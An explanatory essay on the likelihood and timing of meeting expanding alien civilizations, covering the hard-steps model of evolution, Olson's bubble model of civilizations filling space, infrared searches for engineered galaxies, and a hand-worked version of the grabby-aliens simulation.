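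Removing those theories cuts the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 26% to 2.4%. The chance that we are alone in the galaxy falls less, from 48% to 32%. The starting figures of 26% and 48% are lower than the original 38% and 52%. A spread of 50 in natural logarithms, or about 22 powers of ten, reproduces the lower figures, whereas Sandberg and colleagues used 50 powers of ten. With either spread, removing the theories would eliminate nearly all of the lower tail.

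One reply is that observing one civilization, our own, doesn't reveal how often civilizations arise. If the universe extends far beyond what we can see, civilizations arise somewhere in it even if they are extraordinarily rare, and each will count at least itself in its own observable universe.

Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who rejects this kind of reasoning. If a coin lands heads many times in a row, we should suspect the coin, even though the result is now certain. Our existence is different, because somebody would have been there to see tails, but nobody can see a universe without observers. The self-indication assumption would still count against a nearly empty universe, because such a universe has so few observers. Under the self-sampling assumption, a universe in which we are the only observers can be acceptable.

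Even if the objection is right, there might be no other civilization within reach. If theory predicts one civilization per observable universe, they calculate a 42% chance that another exists besides ours. It could be anywhere in that volume, and a traveler from Earth could still reach less than 5% of the galaxies there.

### The hard-steps model

The physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our own appearance that observers like us must be rare. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) retraces his argument. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 Gyr old, about halfway through the Sun's 10 Gyr lifetime. The pace of evolution has no obvious connection to how fast a star burns its fuel, so the time evolution normally needs to produce observers could be far shorter or far longer than the Sun's lifetime.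 If it were far shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. Carter concluded that it is far longer, in which case most planets never produce observers, and the few that do tend to produce them late.

The mathematics is short. Suppose evolution needs n steps in a fixed order, and each step i has a constant chance of 1/a_i per unit of time once the previous one is complete. The expected wait for that step is then a_i. A step is hard if a_i is much longer than T, the time for which the planet stays habitable. In that case, the chance that the step happens in any short interval dt is very nearly dt/a_i, whether the interval comes early or late. Multiplying these chances for all n steps, and adding up every possible set of dates in the right order, gives

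P(T) ≈ ∫ dt_1 … dt_n / (a_1 × … × a_n), taken over 0 < t_1 < … < t_n < T

= T^n / (n! × a_1 × … × a_n)

The n! appears because the dates of n steps can fall in n! orders and only one is right. If two hard steps have expected waits of 100 and 1,000 Gyr, a planet that stays habitable for 5 Gyr has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of completing both. A planet habitable for twice as long has four times the chance.

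The final formula does not depend on the dates of the steps, so among the planets that succeed, every set of dates in the right order is equally likely. The dates are spread like n darts thrown at random at a timeline of length T. The darts divide the timeline into n + 1 gaps with the same average length, so each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the same average time is left after the last one. In the example, each step takes 1.7 Gyr on average on the planets that complete both, even though one is ten times as hard as the other.

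Hanson and colleagues explain how other kinds of steps fit into the same formula. Easy steps and fixed delays only shorten the time available for the hard ones. A step that either succeeds at once or fails forever lowers the number of civilizations but does not change the power n. They treat whatever still separates us from becoming an expanding civilization as either this kind of step or a short delay, so a low q makes rivals rarer without changing how their numbers grow. Medical researchers have used the same model since 1953 to describe cancer, in which a single cell has to collect several unlikely mutations, usually six or seven. They have confirmed the power law for cancer using millions of cases.

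### Counting the steps on Earth

Intelligence is known to have evolved only once. Since the time left over averages T/(n + 1), Carter's original figures of 10 Gyr in total and 5 Gyr remaining fit a single hard step, and he proposed one or two. But later climate models suggest that extreme heat or a lack of carbon dioxide for plants will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life long before the Sun dies. Carter revised the count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

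Hanson and colleagues use a window of 5.4 Gyr, of which 1.1 Gyr remains. Setting 5.4/(n + 1) equal to 1.1 gives 3.9 steps. They then set it equal to the time life took to appear, about 0.4 Gyr, and get 12.5 steps. Estimates of that time range from 0.2 to 0.8 Gyr, so the result could be anywhere from 5.7 to 26. They settle on a middle value of six and a plausible range of 3 to 12.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because each depends on a single gap, and random gaps vary a lot. The chance that a given gap is longer than x is (1 − x/T)^n. With six hard steps, there is a 25% chance of having at least 1.1 Gyr left and a 37% chance that the first step takes 0.4 Gyr or less. With three steps, these chances are 50% and 21%, and with twelve they are 6% and 60%. The Earth's record is compatible with any number of steps in this range, and two durations cannot narrow it much.

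The estimate of 12.5 also assumes that the origin of life was a hard step. If life starts easily, as Kipping's odds suggest, those 0.4 Gyr are just a delay, and the remaining 5.0 Gyr, with 1.1 Gyr left over, gives about 3.5 steps. But even the simplest known organisms are very complex, which Hanson and colleagues take as a hint that some hard steps may have happened elsewhere before life reached Earth, and that would raise n.

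### Why we look early

Under this kind of power law, planets that stay habitable for longer have a much higher chance of producing a civilization. With six hard steps, ten times the lifetime gives a million times the chance. Small stars burn their fuel slowly, so they last far longer than the Sun. The table compares the chance per planet, using the star counts and lifetimes that Spahn and Teufl use and assuming that a planet's habitable period is proportional to its star's lifetime.

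| Type of star | Share of stars | Lifetime | Chance per planet, n = 2 | Chance per planet, n = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, like the Sun | 7.6% | 12 Gyr | 1 | 1 |
| Orange dwarf | 12.1% | 25 Gyr | 4 | 82 |
| Red dwarf | 76.6% | 700 Gyr | 3,400 | 39 billion |

The largest figures somewhat overstate the difference, because the power law holds only while steps are hard. A step with an expected wait of 100 Gyr is hard on a planet of the Sun but easy on a planet that lasts 700 Gyr. Even so, if red dwarf planets are habitable and several steps are hard, nearly all civilizations should arise around red dwarfs, and most should arise long after today.

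Hanson and colleagues calculated how early this makes us. For each date in cosmic history, they added up the planets that had formed by then and were still habitable, weighting each one by its age according to the power law. They assumed that the formation of suitable stars peaks about 12 Gyr after the Big Bang, because exploding stars would have sterilized many earlier planets. They then ranked today's date, 13.8 Gyr, among all the dates at which civilizations would appear if none prevented others from arising.

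If planets can stay habitable for more than a trillion years, we are among the first 1% of advanced civilizations to arise, except when the number of hard steps, n, is below about 1.5 and small stars are heavily penalized. With six hard steps, we are among the first 10.6% even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 Gyr. We are similarly early with three steps and a limit of 15 Gyr, or with two steps and a limit of 20 Gyr. The grabby aliens model explains our early date by a deadline, since expanding civilizations would fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Cook disputes this explanation with an argument that depends on how we should reason from our own existence.

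Their calculation also gives some evidence against a high n. A planet that formed 4 Gyr before the Earth and was still habitable would have had 8.6 Gyr by now instead of 4.6 Gyr. At n = 6, it would be 43 times as likely as the Earth to have produced a civilization by now, so most civilizations that exist today should orbit stars much older than the Sun. They find that if planets can stay habitable for more than 20 Gyr, fewer than about 10% of the stars with civilizations would be as young as the Sun, unless n is about four or less. They conclude that either n is fairly low or some of the steps happened on an older planet and life then traveled to Earth.

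### Are red dwarf planets habitable?

A red dwarf is so dim that a planet has to orbit close to it to stay warm. At that distance, the planet may always keep the same face toward the star and may lose its atmosphere to stellar flares. Red dwarfs also emit little of the ultraviolet light that may have helped life begin. If these problems rule out complex life, the long lifetimes in the table don't matter.

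*Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2019) argues that, in a model with four hard steps, observers would be unlikely to orbit a yellow star unless planets that keep one face toward their star are uninhabitable. Since we do orbit a yellow star, anyone who accepts hard steps has some reason to doubt that life arises around red dwarfs, where such planets are expected to be common. Another possible explanation is that the hard-steps model is wrong.

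Hanson and colleagues reply that planets around small stars would have to be almost entirely unsuitable, not just less suitable, to change the result. They repeated the calculation with a penalty that makes a star of a tenth of the Sun's mass about a thousand times less likely to host life, and we still came out early, because a factor of a thousand is small compared with a factor of billions. They add that the usual objections assume advanced life must follow a path like Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered by deep oceans, where flares and a permanent night side would matter much less.

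Ocean worlds might also pose difficulties, since nobody knows how a species living entirely under water would develop fire or metalworking. Excluding small stars completely removes most of the puzzle. Being in the first 10.6% has about a one-in-ten chance, so it is poor evidence for any particular explanation. Being in the first 1% would be more striking, but that result requires planets that stay habitable for a trillion years.

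The estimate of n stays the same whichever side is right, because it comes from Earth's history. Red dwarfs mainly affect how many civilizations will arise in the far future, and those that arise hundreds of billions of years from now won't affect a meeting in the next two billion.

### Were the steps really hard?

Mills and colleagues argue that there may have been no hard steps at all. The usual list has five: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. Researchers have considered these improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once.

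They offer other explanations for this. Similar steps may have happened several times without leaving a trace. Biologists long believed that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they found an amoeba whose ancestors did the same independently within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, nobody would recognize their fossils. An organism that takes a step can also fill its niche so completely that no other can repeat the step, or can change the planet so that the step becomes impossible. The oxygen in today's air, for instance, would destroy the chemistry from which life probably began.

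If the steps were easy, something else must explain why we appeared so late, and Mills and colleagues point to the slow rise of oxygen. The air had almost none until between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. People need at least 53% to 59% of today's level to live permanently, and open fires need about 88%. The air has reliably held enough for people for only about the last 400 million years, or 9% of the Earth's history, so humans could not have appeared much earlier, however easy their evolution was.

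The timing of the five steps gives some support to this view. The gaps between them range from about 0.5 to 1.4 Gyr. The hard-steps model predicts gaps that are equal only on average, and four gaps placed at random would be this even only about 10% of the time. Researchers have often taken the regular spacing as evidence for hard steps, but it may come from how people chose the list, or from a process that is steadier than chance.

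Oxygen can't explain all five steps, because its rise depended on one of them, photosynthesis. Mills and colleagues suggest that the oceans were at first too hot for photosynthesis, but many climate models give the early Earth a mild climate. Mills and colleagues also accept that the rise of oxygen might have been improbable, in which case it would be a hard step in geology instead of biology. They do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model.

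If they are entirely right, n is close to zero. Civilizations would then appear a few billion years after suitable stars form, and a planet that lasts a hundred times longer would have little advantage. We would no longer look especially early. Civilizations would be common on old planets like Earth, so the lack of any expanding ones would need a different explanation, such as a very low q. If they are only partly right, n is still lower. For example, if only the steps since oxygen rose 2.2 billion years ago were hard, the window shrinks to 3.3 Gyr with 1.1 Gyr remaining, which gives two hard steps.

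Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) respond to this debate in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*. They argue that the transitions to the genetic code and symbolic language, neither of which is on the usual list of five, were hard for a reason that does not depend on their having happened only once. A code is useless without something to read it, and the machinery that reads the genetic code is built from instructions written in that code. The two therefore had to develop together, and a partial version of either would be unstable. They make a similar argument about language. Using game theory, they suggest that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a transition, though they present this as a conjecture and do not estimate how long it should take.

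If they are right, n is about two, the number Carter began with, and the two steps are almost the same as his. All living things share the genetic code, so it must have existed by the time of their last common ancestor, perhaps 4.2 billion years ago, and language came about 4.2 Gyr after that. If two random steps fall in a window of 5.4 Gyr, the chance of a gap that long between them is only about one in twenty. Kipping's evidence that life began quickly also counts against the code being a hard step, since the early date is that of an ancestor that already had the code. If language is the only hard step, n is one.

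### How n changes the ages of our neighbors

The value of n affects meeting times because it determines how long ago other civilizations began. Hanson and colleagues assume that the chance of a civilization having appeared in a given region by time t after the Big Bang grows as t^n. For a region as large as a galaxy, n should be somewhat higher than for a single planet, because new stars keep forming. The table uses that rule and leaves out the effect of territory that earlier civilizations have already taken.

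| Power (n) | Half of all civilizations so far began within the last | Increase in the total over the next billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 Gyr | 15% |
| 6 | 1.5 Gyr | 52% |
| 12 | 0.8 Gyr | 130% |

If n is 12, most expanding civilizations are young, and many that we might eventually meet have not yet begun. If n is 2, half of them have had at least 4 billion years to spread, so the same number of civilizations would by now hold much more of the universe and be easier for us to notice.

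## How expanding civilizations fill space, and why we might see none

The share of the universe that other civilizations already hold depends on when they began and how fast they expand. In 2015, Olson showed how to calculate that share with a method from cosmology. When water boils, bubbles of steam form at random points and grow until they merge. Similar changes in the early universe are called first-order phase transitions, and by the early 1980s cosmologists had a formula for how much of the old state remains at any moment. Olson adapted this method by replacing the bubbles with expanding civilizations.

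### The bubble model

The share of space that is still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′,t) dt′), taken over t′ from 0 to t

Here f(t′) is the appearance rate at an earlier time t′, and V(t′,t) is the comoving volume that a civilization starting at t′ has filled by time t. This volume is a sphere of size (4π/3)d³, where d is the comoving distance the frontier has covered. Olson also allows for a lag, T, between the arrival of the first probes and any visible change, so d is the distance covered by time t − T.

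The formula comes from counting the civilizations expected to have reached a given point in space by time t. A civilization that began at t′ has reached the point only if it began inside a sphere of volume V(t′,t) around that point. The expected number that began inside that sphere during a short interval dt′ is f(t′) × V(t′,t) × dt′. Adding up all the intervals gives the expected number of arrivals. If civilizations begin at random and independently, the chance of no arrivals is e raised to minus that number.

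The sum includes civilizations that would have begun inside territory another civilization already held. If all civilizations expand at the same speed, these make no difference, because their territory would lie entirely inside the earlier civilization's. If speeds differ, a faster civilization could expand beyond the slower one's territory, and the sum would wrongly count the space it reached, so Olson uses a more complicated set of equations.

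Suppose the universe is static and one expanding civilization begins every billion years in each cube of space 10 Gly on a side, so f is 0.001 per cubic Gly per Gyr. This has been going on for 6 Gyr, and frontiers move at half the speed of light. A civilization that began 4 Gyr ago has a radius of 2 Gly and fills 33.5 cubic Gly. Adding up all the start dates gives

f × (π/3) × v³ × 6⁴ = 0.001 × 1.047 × 0.125 × 1,296 = 0.17

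The empty share is exp(−0.17), or 84%, so civilizations hold 16% of space. After another 6 Gyr the sum is 16 times larger and 7% of space is empty. Filling is slow at first and then fast. The universe goes from 10% to 90% full while the time since the first civilization slightly more than doubles.

Olson (2018), in *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope*, gives a simple formula that accounts for cosmic expansion and the history of planet formation. If α is the highest value the appearance rate ever reaches, the share of space still empty today is exp(−1,268 αv³). The rate and speed from the example give 85%, close to the static result.

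In the shortcut, the share of space that civilizations fill depends on their expansion speed v and appearance rate α only through αv³, so civilizations that expand a tenth as fast have to appear a thousand times as often to fill the same share.

### Head starts, rivals and delays

Olson's 2015 paper follows several scenarios through cosmic history. In the baseline, frontiers advance at half the speed of light after a lag of 100 million years, and about one new civilization appears per 100 cubic Gly per Gyr, ten times the rate in the example above. Olson chose this baseline for its convenient timescales and does not present it as the most probable case. In it, civilizations start appearing in significant numbers about 7.5 Gyr after the Big Bang and have filled 88% of the universe by today.

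In this scenario, a very early civilization ends up with hundreds of times the volume of one that begins today. A civilization that begins today gets 0.31 cubic Gly on average, about 300 times the volume of the Virgo supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Without rivals, it could eventually reach about 2,500 cubic Gly at the same speed. Civilizations that began earlier would therefore take almost all the volume that an AI setting out from Earth could otherwise have reached.

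The lag between the first probes and visible change usually has little effect on the speed of the visible boundary. According to Olson's 2018 paper, even a lag of 100 million years, which is very long for settling a galaxy, changes that speed by less than 1% for nearly all of the period in which expanding civilizations could have existed.

A much longer lag combined with a very high speed can hide an expansion almost completely. Olson ran a scenario with probes at 94% of light speed and a lag of 800 million years. In it, the universe is now 98.8% full, but the change is visible from only 2.5% of the remaining space. This happens because the universe expands during the lag. The probes pass through a region when the universe is smaller, so each light-year of travel covers more comoving distance. The light that reveals the change leaves 800 million years later, when each light-year covers less.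 The visible boundary can then stay ahead of its own light, although no probe travels faster than light, because each region changes a fixed time after the probes arrive.

Expansion stays hidden only at extreme parameter values. Even 7.5 Gyr after the Big Bang, a lag of half a billion years hides it only if the probes travel at about 95% of light speed. In the baseline scenario, engineered galaxies are visible from almost everywhere by about 12.5 Gyr, more than a billion years ago. If civilizations were that common and expanded at half the speed of light, we should be able to see engineered galaxies.

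### Why fast civilizations are hard to see

A spacetime diagram can show Earth today as a dot at the top, with distance running sideways and the past running downward. If the axes are comoving distance and conformal time, the paths of the light reaching us now are two straight lines sloping down and outward from the dot. Light from any civilization that began between these lines has had time to reach us.

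Two steeper lines from the same dot show how far a frontier moving at speed v could have come. A civilization that began between the steeper lines would have reached Earth already. We find no one here, so no expanding civilization began in that region. Any civilization we can see must have begun in one of the two wedges between the steep lines and the light lines, and the wedges get thinner as v approaches the speed of light, c.

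The share of the region that lies in the wedges is easy to calculate. Let η be the conformal time between a civilization's beginning and now. Light has reached us from everywhere within a sphere of radius cη, and a frontier has reached us from everywhere within a smaller sphere of radius vη. The share of the larger sphere that lies outside the smaller one is

[(cη)³ − (vη)³] / (cη)³ = 1 − (v/c)³

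Since η cancels, the share is the same for every starting date and does not depend on how the appearance rate has changed. This result assumes that every civilization expands at the same constant speed and changes its territory as soon as it arrives.

Olson (2017) uses this in *Life-hostile conditions in the early universe can increase the present-day odds* to calculate the expected number of visible civilizations, which is (c/v)³ − 1 times the sum in the bubble formula. The chance that we see none is therefore the empty share g raised to the power (c/v)³ − 1. The last two columns of the table give the chance of at least one visible civilization, assuming perfect telescopes.

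| Frontier speed (share of light speed) | Origins in view that have not reached us | Chance of seeing one if 10% of space is taken | Chance if 50% is taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 52% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 49% | 10% | 48% |
| 0.9 | 27% | 4% | 23% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 2% | 11% |
| 0.99 | 3% | 0.3% | 2% |

If civilizations expand at 95% of light speed, they could hold half the universe and we would still have an 89% chance of seeing none of them. If they expand at half the speed of light, seeing none would be very surprising.

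Hanson uses this to estimate how fast civilizations expand. In *Why We Can't See Grabby Aliens*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reports that when a typical grabby civilization begins in his simulations, others already hold about 40% of space. If 40% were taken now, our chance of seeing no other civilizations would be 3% if they expanded at half the speed of light, 61% at 0.8 of light speed and 92% at 0.95. These figures somewhat overstate the case against slow expansion, because 40% is an average and some civilizations begin when much less space is taken.

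A commenter on the post objected that the explanation depends entirely on the assumed speed. Hanson separately expects high speeds because civilizations competing for territory will take it as fast as they can. Olson also expects them to converge on roughly the same speed, because going faster gets much harder near the practical limit, whatever that is. Armstrong and Sandberg's designs, which reach 50% to 99% of light speed, suggest that the limit could be high.

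Only if civilizations are common does an empty sky suggest that they expand fast. If the nearest one began 50 Gly away, we would see none, however fast they expanded. An empty sky is therefore evidence against civilizations that are both slow and common, but it doesn't show whether the real ones are fast, rare or both.

A visible civilization would probably take up a large part of the sky. If civilizations began 5 billion years ago in a static universe and expanded at 80% of light speed, those that began within 4 billion light-years would already have reached us, and those beyond 5 billion light-years would not yet be visible. One that began 4.5 billion light-years away would now appear about 19 degrees across, nearly 40 times the width of the full moon. Only those in roughly the outermost 16 million light-years of the shell between those two distances, about 2% of its volume, would look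 smaller than the moon. Hanson concludes that deeper searches for small, distant patches are unlikely to succeed.

In *Once we can see them, it's too late*, the computer scientist Aaronson assumes that civilizations expand at nearly the speed of light, which would give us very little warning before one arrived. If a civilization 2.4 billion light-years away expanded at half the speed of light, its light would reach us 2.4 billion years before its frontier did.

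### How many should be visible?

The calculations so far take the filled share of space as given. To estimate the number of visible civilizations, Olson set the appearance rate by assuming that humanity arrived at a fairly typical date among civilizations that arise in untouched galaxies. He worked through 81 cases, combining nine speeds, three histories of the appearance rate and three assumptions about how late humanity arrived. The table gives some results for his basic history of the appearance rate.

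| Frontier speed (share of light speed) | We arrived at the average date | One standard deviation late | Two standard deviations late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 450 | 1,700 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 16 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 3.2 | 12 |
| 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

At 0.9 of light speed, the expected number is below one in all nine cases. The civilizations are also far away. At half the speed of light, if we are one standard deviation late, we would have to search out to 2.3 billion light-years to expect to find one.

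Olson's 2018 paper sets a rough upper limit on the rate at which expanding civilizations appear. At that limit, 63% of the universe is already full, and we are among the last 7% to 10% of civilizations at our stage to arise in untouched galaxies. We should expect to see seven expanding civilizations if they expand at half the speed of light, and just under one if they expand at 0.8 times the speed of light. These numbers fall in proportion to the rate, so if the true rate is a tenth of the limit, we should expect to see fewer than one at either speed. With one very broad prior distribution for the rate, similar to Lacki's, the chance that the rate lies within a factor of ten of the limit is only about 3% to 10%. Olson therefore treats an empty sky as the default expectation, even if the universe already holds many expanding civilizations.

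A more dangerous early universe would not resolve the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations. Exploding stars and gamma-ray bursts, the brightest explosions known, could have delayed life everywhere. If they prevented early expanding civilizations, less territory would have been taken by now, so civilizations must have appeared more often since then for our date to be typical. Olson finds that this raises the expected number visible today in all of his cases. This result does not hold without the assumption that our date is typical.

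### Searches for engineered galaxies

Astronomers have looked for galaxies that a civilization has changed, mostly by searching for heat. A civilization that uses energy from starlight has to give off that energy as heat, and if its equipment runs at 100 to 600 kelvin (about −170°C to 330°C), it glows in the infrared. On the scale that the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964, a Type III civilization uses most of the starlight of a galaxy.

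The survey of about 100,000 galaxies that Cook cites is G-HAT, short for Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) describes its method, which balances the energy a civilization takes in against the energy it must give off. The data come from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths. For *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (2015), Griffith, Wright and colleagues began with 202,851 objects that looked larger than a point of light at 12 micrometers. They removed artifacts, stars and crowded regions of the sky, inspected about 76,000 images by eye, and ended with a catalog of the 563 reddest objects. They estimated that about 100,000 galaxies were near and large enough to have appeared in the catalog if they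 had glowed strongly.

No galaxy in the survey could be turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty galaxies, including Arp 220, had enough infrared light to be consistent with more than 50%. Griffith and colleagues think this light is natural, since galaxies forming many stars contain hot dust that glows in the same way. Their calculation treats every galaxy as a mixture of old stars and waste heat, so it counts any light from dust toward the civilization's total, which makes the limit conservative. The limit also assumes that the civilization runs on starlight. If it uses another source of energy, the survey rules out only an output above 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight.

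Later searches tried to distinguish a civilization's waste heat from the infrared glow of dust. Young stars produce infrared and radio waves in a fairly constant proportion, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. *The application of the Mid-IR radio correlation to the Ĝ sample* (2015) proposes using this to check 93 little-studied galaxies that G-HAT had flagged. Chen and Garrett (2021), in *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources*, applied the same idea to 16,367 objects and found four with unusually little radio emission for their infrared light. They kept two as possible hosts because astronomers knew little about them. An unusual ratio in a barely studied galaxy is a reason to look again, but it is weak evidence of a civilization.

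G-HAT would miss a civilization that gives off its heat at a very low temperature, which is the most efficient way to use energy. Lacki (2016), in *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist*, searched for galaxies wrapped in a screen only slightly warmer than the radiation left over from the Big Bang. No source in a Planck satellite catalog had the right spectrum. Lacki concluded that Type III societies are so rare that they basically do not exist in the observable universe. That conclusion goes well beyond what the search tested, because it covered about three million galaxies and could detect only those completely hidden by a screen.

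Two searches published in 2026 reached much lower levels of energy use. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, used 19,617 galaxies and counted all of their light at 12 and 22 micrometers as possible waste heat. At 300 kelvin, the typical galaxy could be emitting waste heat equal to at most 1.8% of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. With 95% confidence, no more than 0.016% of nearby galaxies, or about one in 6,200, produce waste heat equal to 21% or more of that starlight.

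In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) object that this approach can set upper limits but can never detect anything. The approach also uses one fixed value for starlight instead of each galaxy's own, and it excludes galaxies whose infrared colors suggest an active black hole or intense star formation, even though a Type III civilization could have the same colors. Huang and colleagues had already raised this last problem, and found that including those galaxies barely changed their population limits.

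Curtis and colleagues fitted a full model of stars, gas, dust and black holes to 129 galaxies, using measurements at 24 wavelengths from ultraviolet to infrared. Collectors around stars would dim the starlight and add an equal amount of infrared light, so the model included both effects. They tested it by adding artificial signals to the real data 1,419 times. In galaxies that form few new stars, they could detect a civilization using as little as 4% to 5% of the starlight. The model could explain the light from all 129 galaxies without a civilization. Because the sample is small, up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have a civilization using a quarter of the starlight.

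Radio searches have also found nothing. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) estimates that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies broadcasts with the power of a Type III civilization. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (2024) reports no signals from 1,317 galaxies, but the search could detect only signals above about 10^22 watts, far more than the roughly 10^17 watts of sunlight that reach the Earth. An expanding AI might have no reason to broadcast, but it would have to give off heat if it used much energy.

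### What the searches rule out

An expanding civilization takes whole regions, so if our galaxy is empty, its neighbors probably are too, and a survey of 100,000 galaxies amounts to fewer than 100,000 independent tests. In the worked example, with frontiers at half the speed of light and 16% of space taken, a perfect search out to 0.3 Gly would have only about a 4% chance of finding a filled galaxy, though the chance that one is visible somewhere in the sky is about 70%. Half of the galaxies that Huang and colleagues used lie within about 0.28 Gly, so even a perfect version of that search would probably have found nothing.

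Slower expanders should be easier to detect. If civilizations expand at 1% of light speed, filling the same 16% of space takes 125,000 times as many of them. By the same calculation, more than 100 separate territories should then be visible within 0.3 Gly, and G-HAT would almost certainly have found some if these civilizations used most of their starlight. At 10% of light speed, the chance of finding any is about 44%, so a null result would be only mild evidence against them. Olson thinks existing searches probably rule out his slowest scenarios if we arrived two standard deviations late, in which case the nearest filled galaxies should be less than about 100 million light-years away.

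The searches provide less evidence about civilizations that use a small share of starlight, because G-HAT could not separate their waste heat from that of dust. The 2026 searches can detect these smaller shares, but they cover far fewer galaxies. A galaxy whose first probes arrived recently might not have changed yet, and some kinds of expansion might never become visible.

To test whether faster expanders exist, astronomers would have to search out to billions of light-years, well beyond the galaxies that G-HAT studied. Olson expects any discovery there to be a large group of altered galaxies with a clear boundary, since a civilization able to fill one galaxy is likely to go on to others. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies with existing infrared measurements. Even a perfect search of the whole sky could miss the fastest civilizations, because light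 from most of those close enough to meet us soon may not have reached Earth yet.

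## The grabby-aliens model and its estimate of the first meeting

Olson's bubble model requires a history of the rate at which expanding civilizations appear, and the one he uses depends on when planets formed. Hanson and colleagues replaced it with a single curve, the power law from the hard-steps model. That left three numbers, and they estimated each from one observation. They then simulated a universe of expanding civilizations and estimated that the first meeting is 200 million to 2 billion years away.

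### Assumptions and parameters

In the model, grabby civilizations visibly change their territory, keep rivals from arising there and last until another one displaces them. They all expand at the same speed and begin at random places, on dates that follow the power law. Together, these assumptions rule out the "zoo hypothesis", in which aliens already hold our region and hide from us.

The chance that a region about the size of a galaxy has produced a grabby civilization by time t is (t/k)^n, if no other civilization has reached it first. The power n sets how steeply the number of civilizations rises over time, and the timescale k sets how common they are. With n = 6, doubling k makes them 64 times rarer. The third parameter is v, the speed at which a civilization's frontier expands.

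| Parameter | Observation that fixes it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Power n | How long life took to appear on Earth, and how long the Earth will stay habitable | 6, with a plausible range of 3 to 12 |
| Timescale k | Today's date, 13.8 Gyr after the Big Bang | Sets the appearance rate to within about a factor of two if n is at least 3 |
| Frontier speed v | No altered regions in our sky | More than half the speed of light |

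The model fixes k by treating today as a random draw from the dates when grabby civilizations start. This assumes that humanity has some chance of giving rise to a grabby civilization within about ten million years, a very short time by cosmic standards, and that nothing about our place or date is unusual. Hanson and colleagues argue that our date is usable even if nothing ever expands from Earth, just as you could judge a strange planet's gravity by how high you could jump without actually jumping.

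The speed estimate comes from counting how many simulated civilizations begin under an empty sky and how many can already see a neighbor. Because of the selection effect that hides fast expanders, a civilization is more likely than not to see nobody only if frontiers move faster than about 75% of light speed. Speeds below a third of light speed fit our empty sky very badly, especially when n is high.

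### A deadline set by others

Grabby civilizations set a deadline for everyone else, because a civilization that begins in empty space must do so before they fill it. If the power in the model's power law is high, the number of grabby civilizations rises so steeply that filling space takes only several billion years.

In the simulation with n = 6, the middle half of starting dates runs from 15.3 to 21.2 Gyr after the Big Bang, so our own date of 13.8 Gyr falls in the first quarter. With n = 12, the middle half runs from 13.5 to 16.0 Gyr, and our date falls just inside it. With no deadline, our date could be in the first 1%.

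These dates are not an independent test, because Hanson and colleagues scaled the simulation to our date. The deadline narrows the spread of dates from trillions of years to a few billion, whichever planets turn out to be habitable. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, an Overcoming Bias post replying to Cook's objection to the deadline explanation, Hanson accepts that very few hard steps or short-lived habitable planets would also explain our date.

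### The simulation by hand

The simulation works in comoving distance and conformal time, and it has five steps.

1. Take a box one unit wide, let time run from 0 to 1, and set the frontier speed to 1.
2. Scatter candidate origins at random places. Draw each date τ so that the chance of a date earlier than τ is τ^(3n). The power is 3n because ordinary time grows as the cube of conformal time.
3. Go through the candidates from earliest to latest. Discard a candidate if its distance from any civilization already kept is less than the time since that civilization began, because the frontier has already arrived.
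4. For each survivor, find when the first frontier from elsewhere would reach its origin. The two frontiers meet midway between that date and the survivor's own starting date.
5. Treat one survivor as humanity, set its date to 13.8 Gyr, and convert every other date with t = 13.8 × (τ/τ_us)³. Then do the same with the other survivors.

Hanson and colleagues used 100 million candidates in each run and averaged five runs. Four candidates on a line are enough to show the method.

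| Candidate | Place | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | Kept, since nobody is earlier |
| C | 0.80 | 0.60 | Kept: 0.60 from A, whose frontier has traveled 0.10 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.70 | Discarded: 0.15 from A, whose frontier has traveled 0.20 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.85 | Discarded: 0.20 from C, whose frontier has traveled 0.25 |

C's frontier would reach A's origin at 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20. The midpoint between 1.20 and A's own start at 0.50 is 0.85, so that is when A and C meet. By then A has traveled 0.35 and C has traveled 0.25, which puts the meeting at place 0.55. If light moves twice as fast as the frontiers, C's frontier first sees A at 0.73 and A's first sees C at 0.77. (The real simulation joins opposite sides of the box, so that no civilization sits at an edge. If the ends of this line were joined, A and C would meet sooner on the other side, at place 0.95 and time 0.75.)

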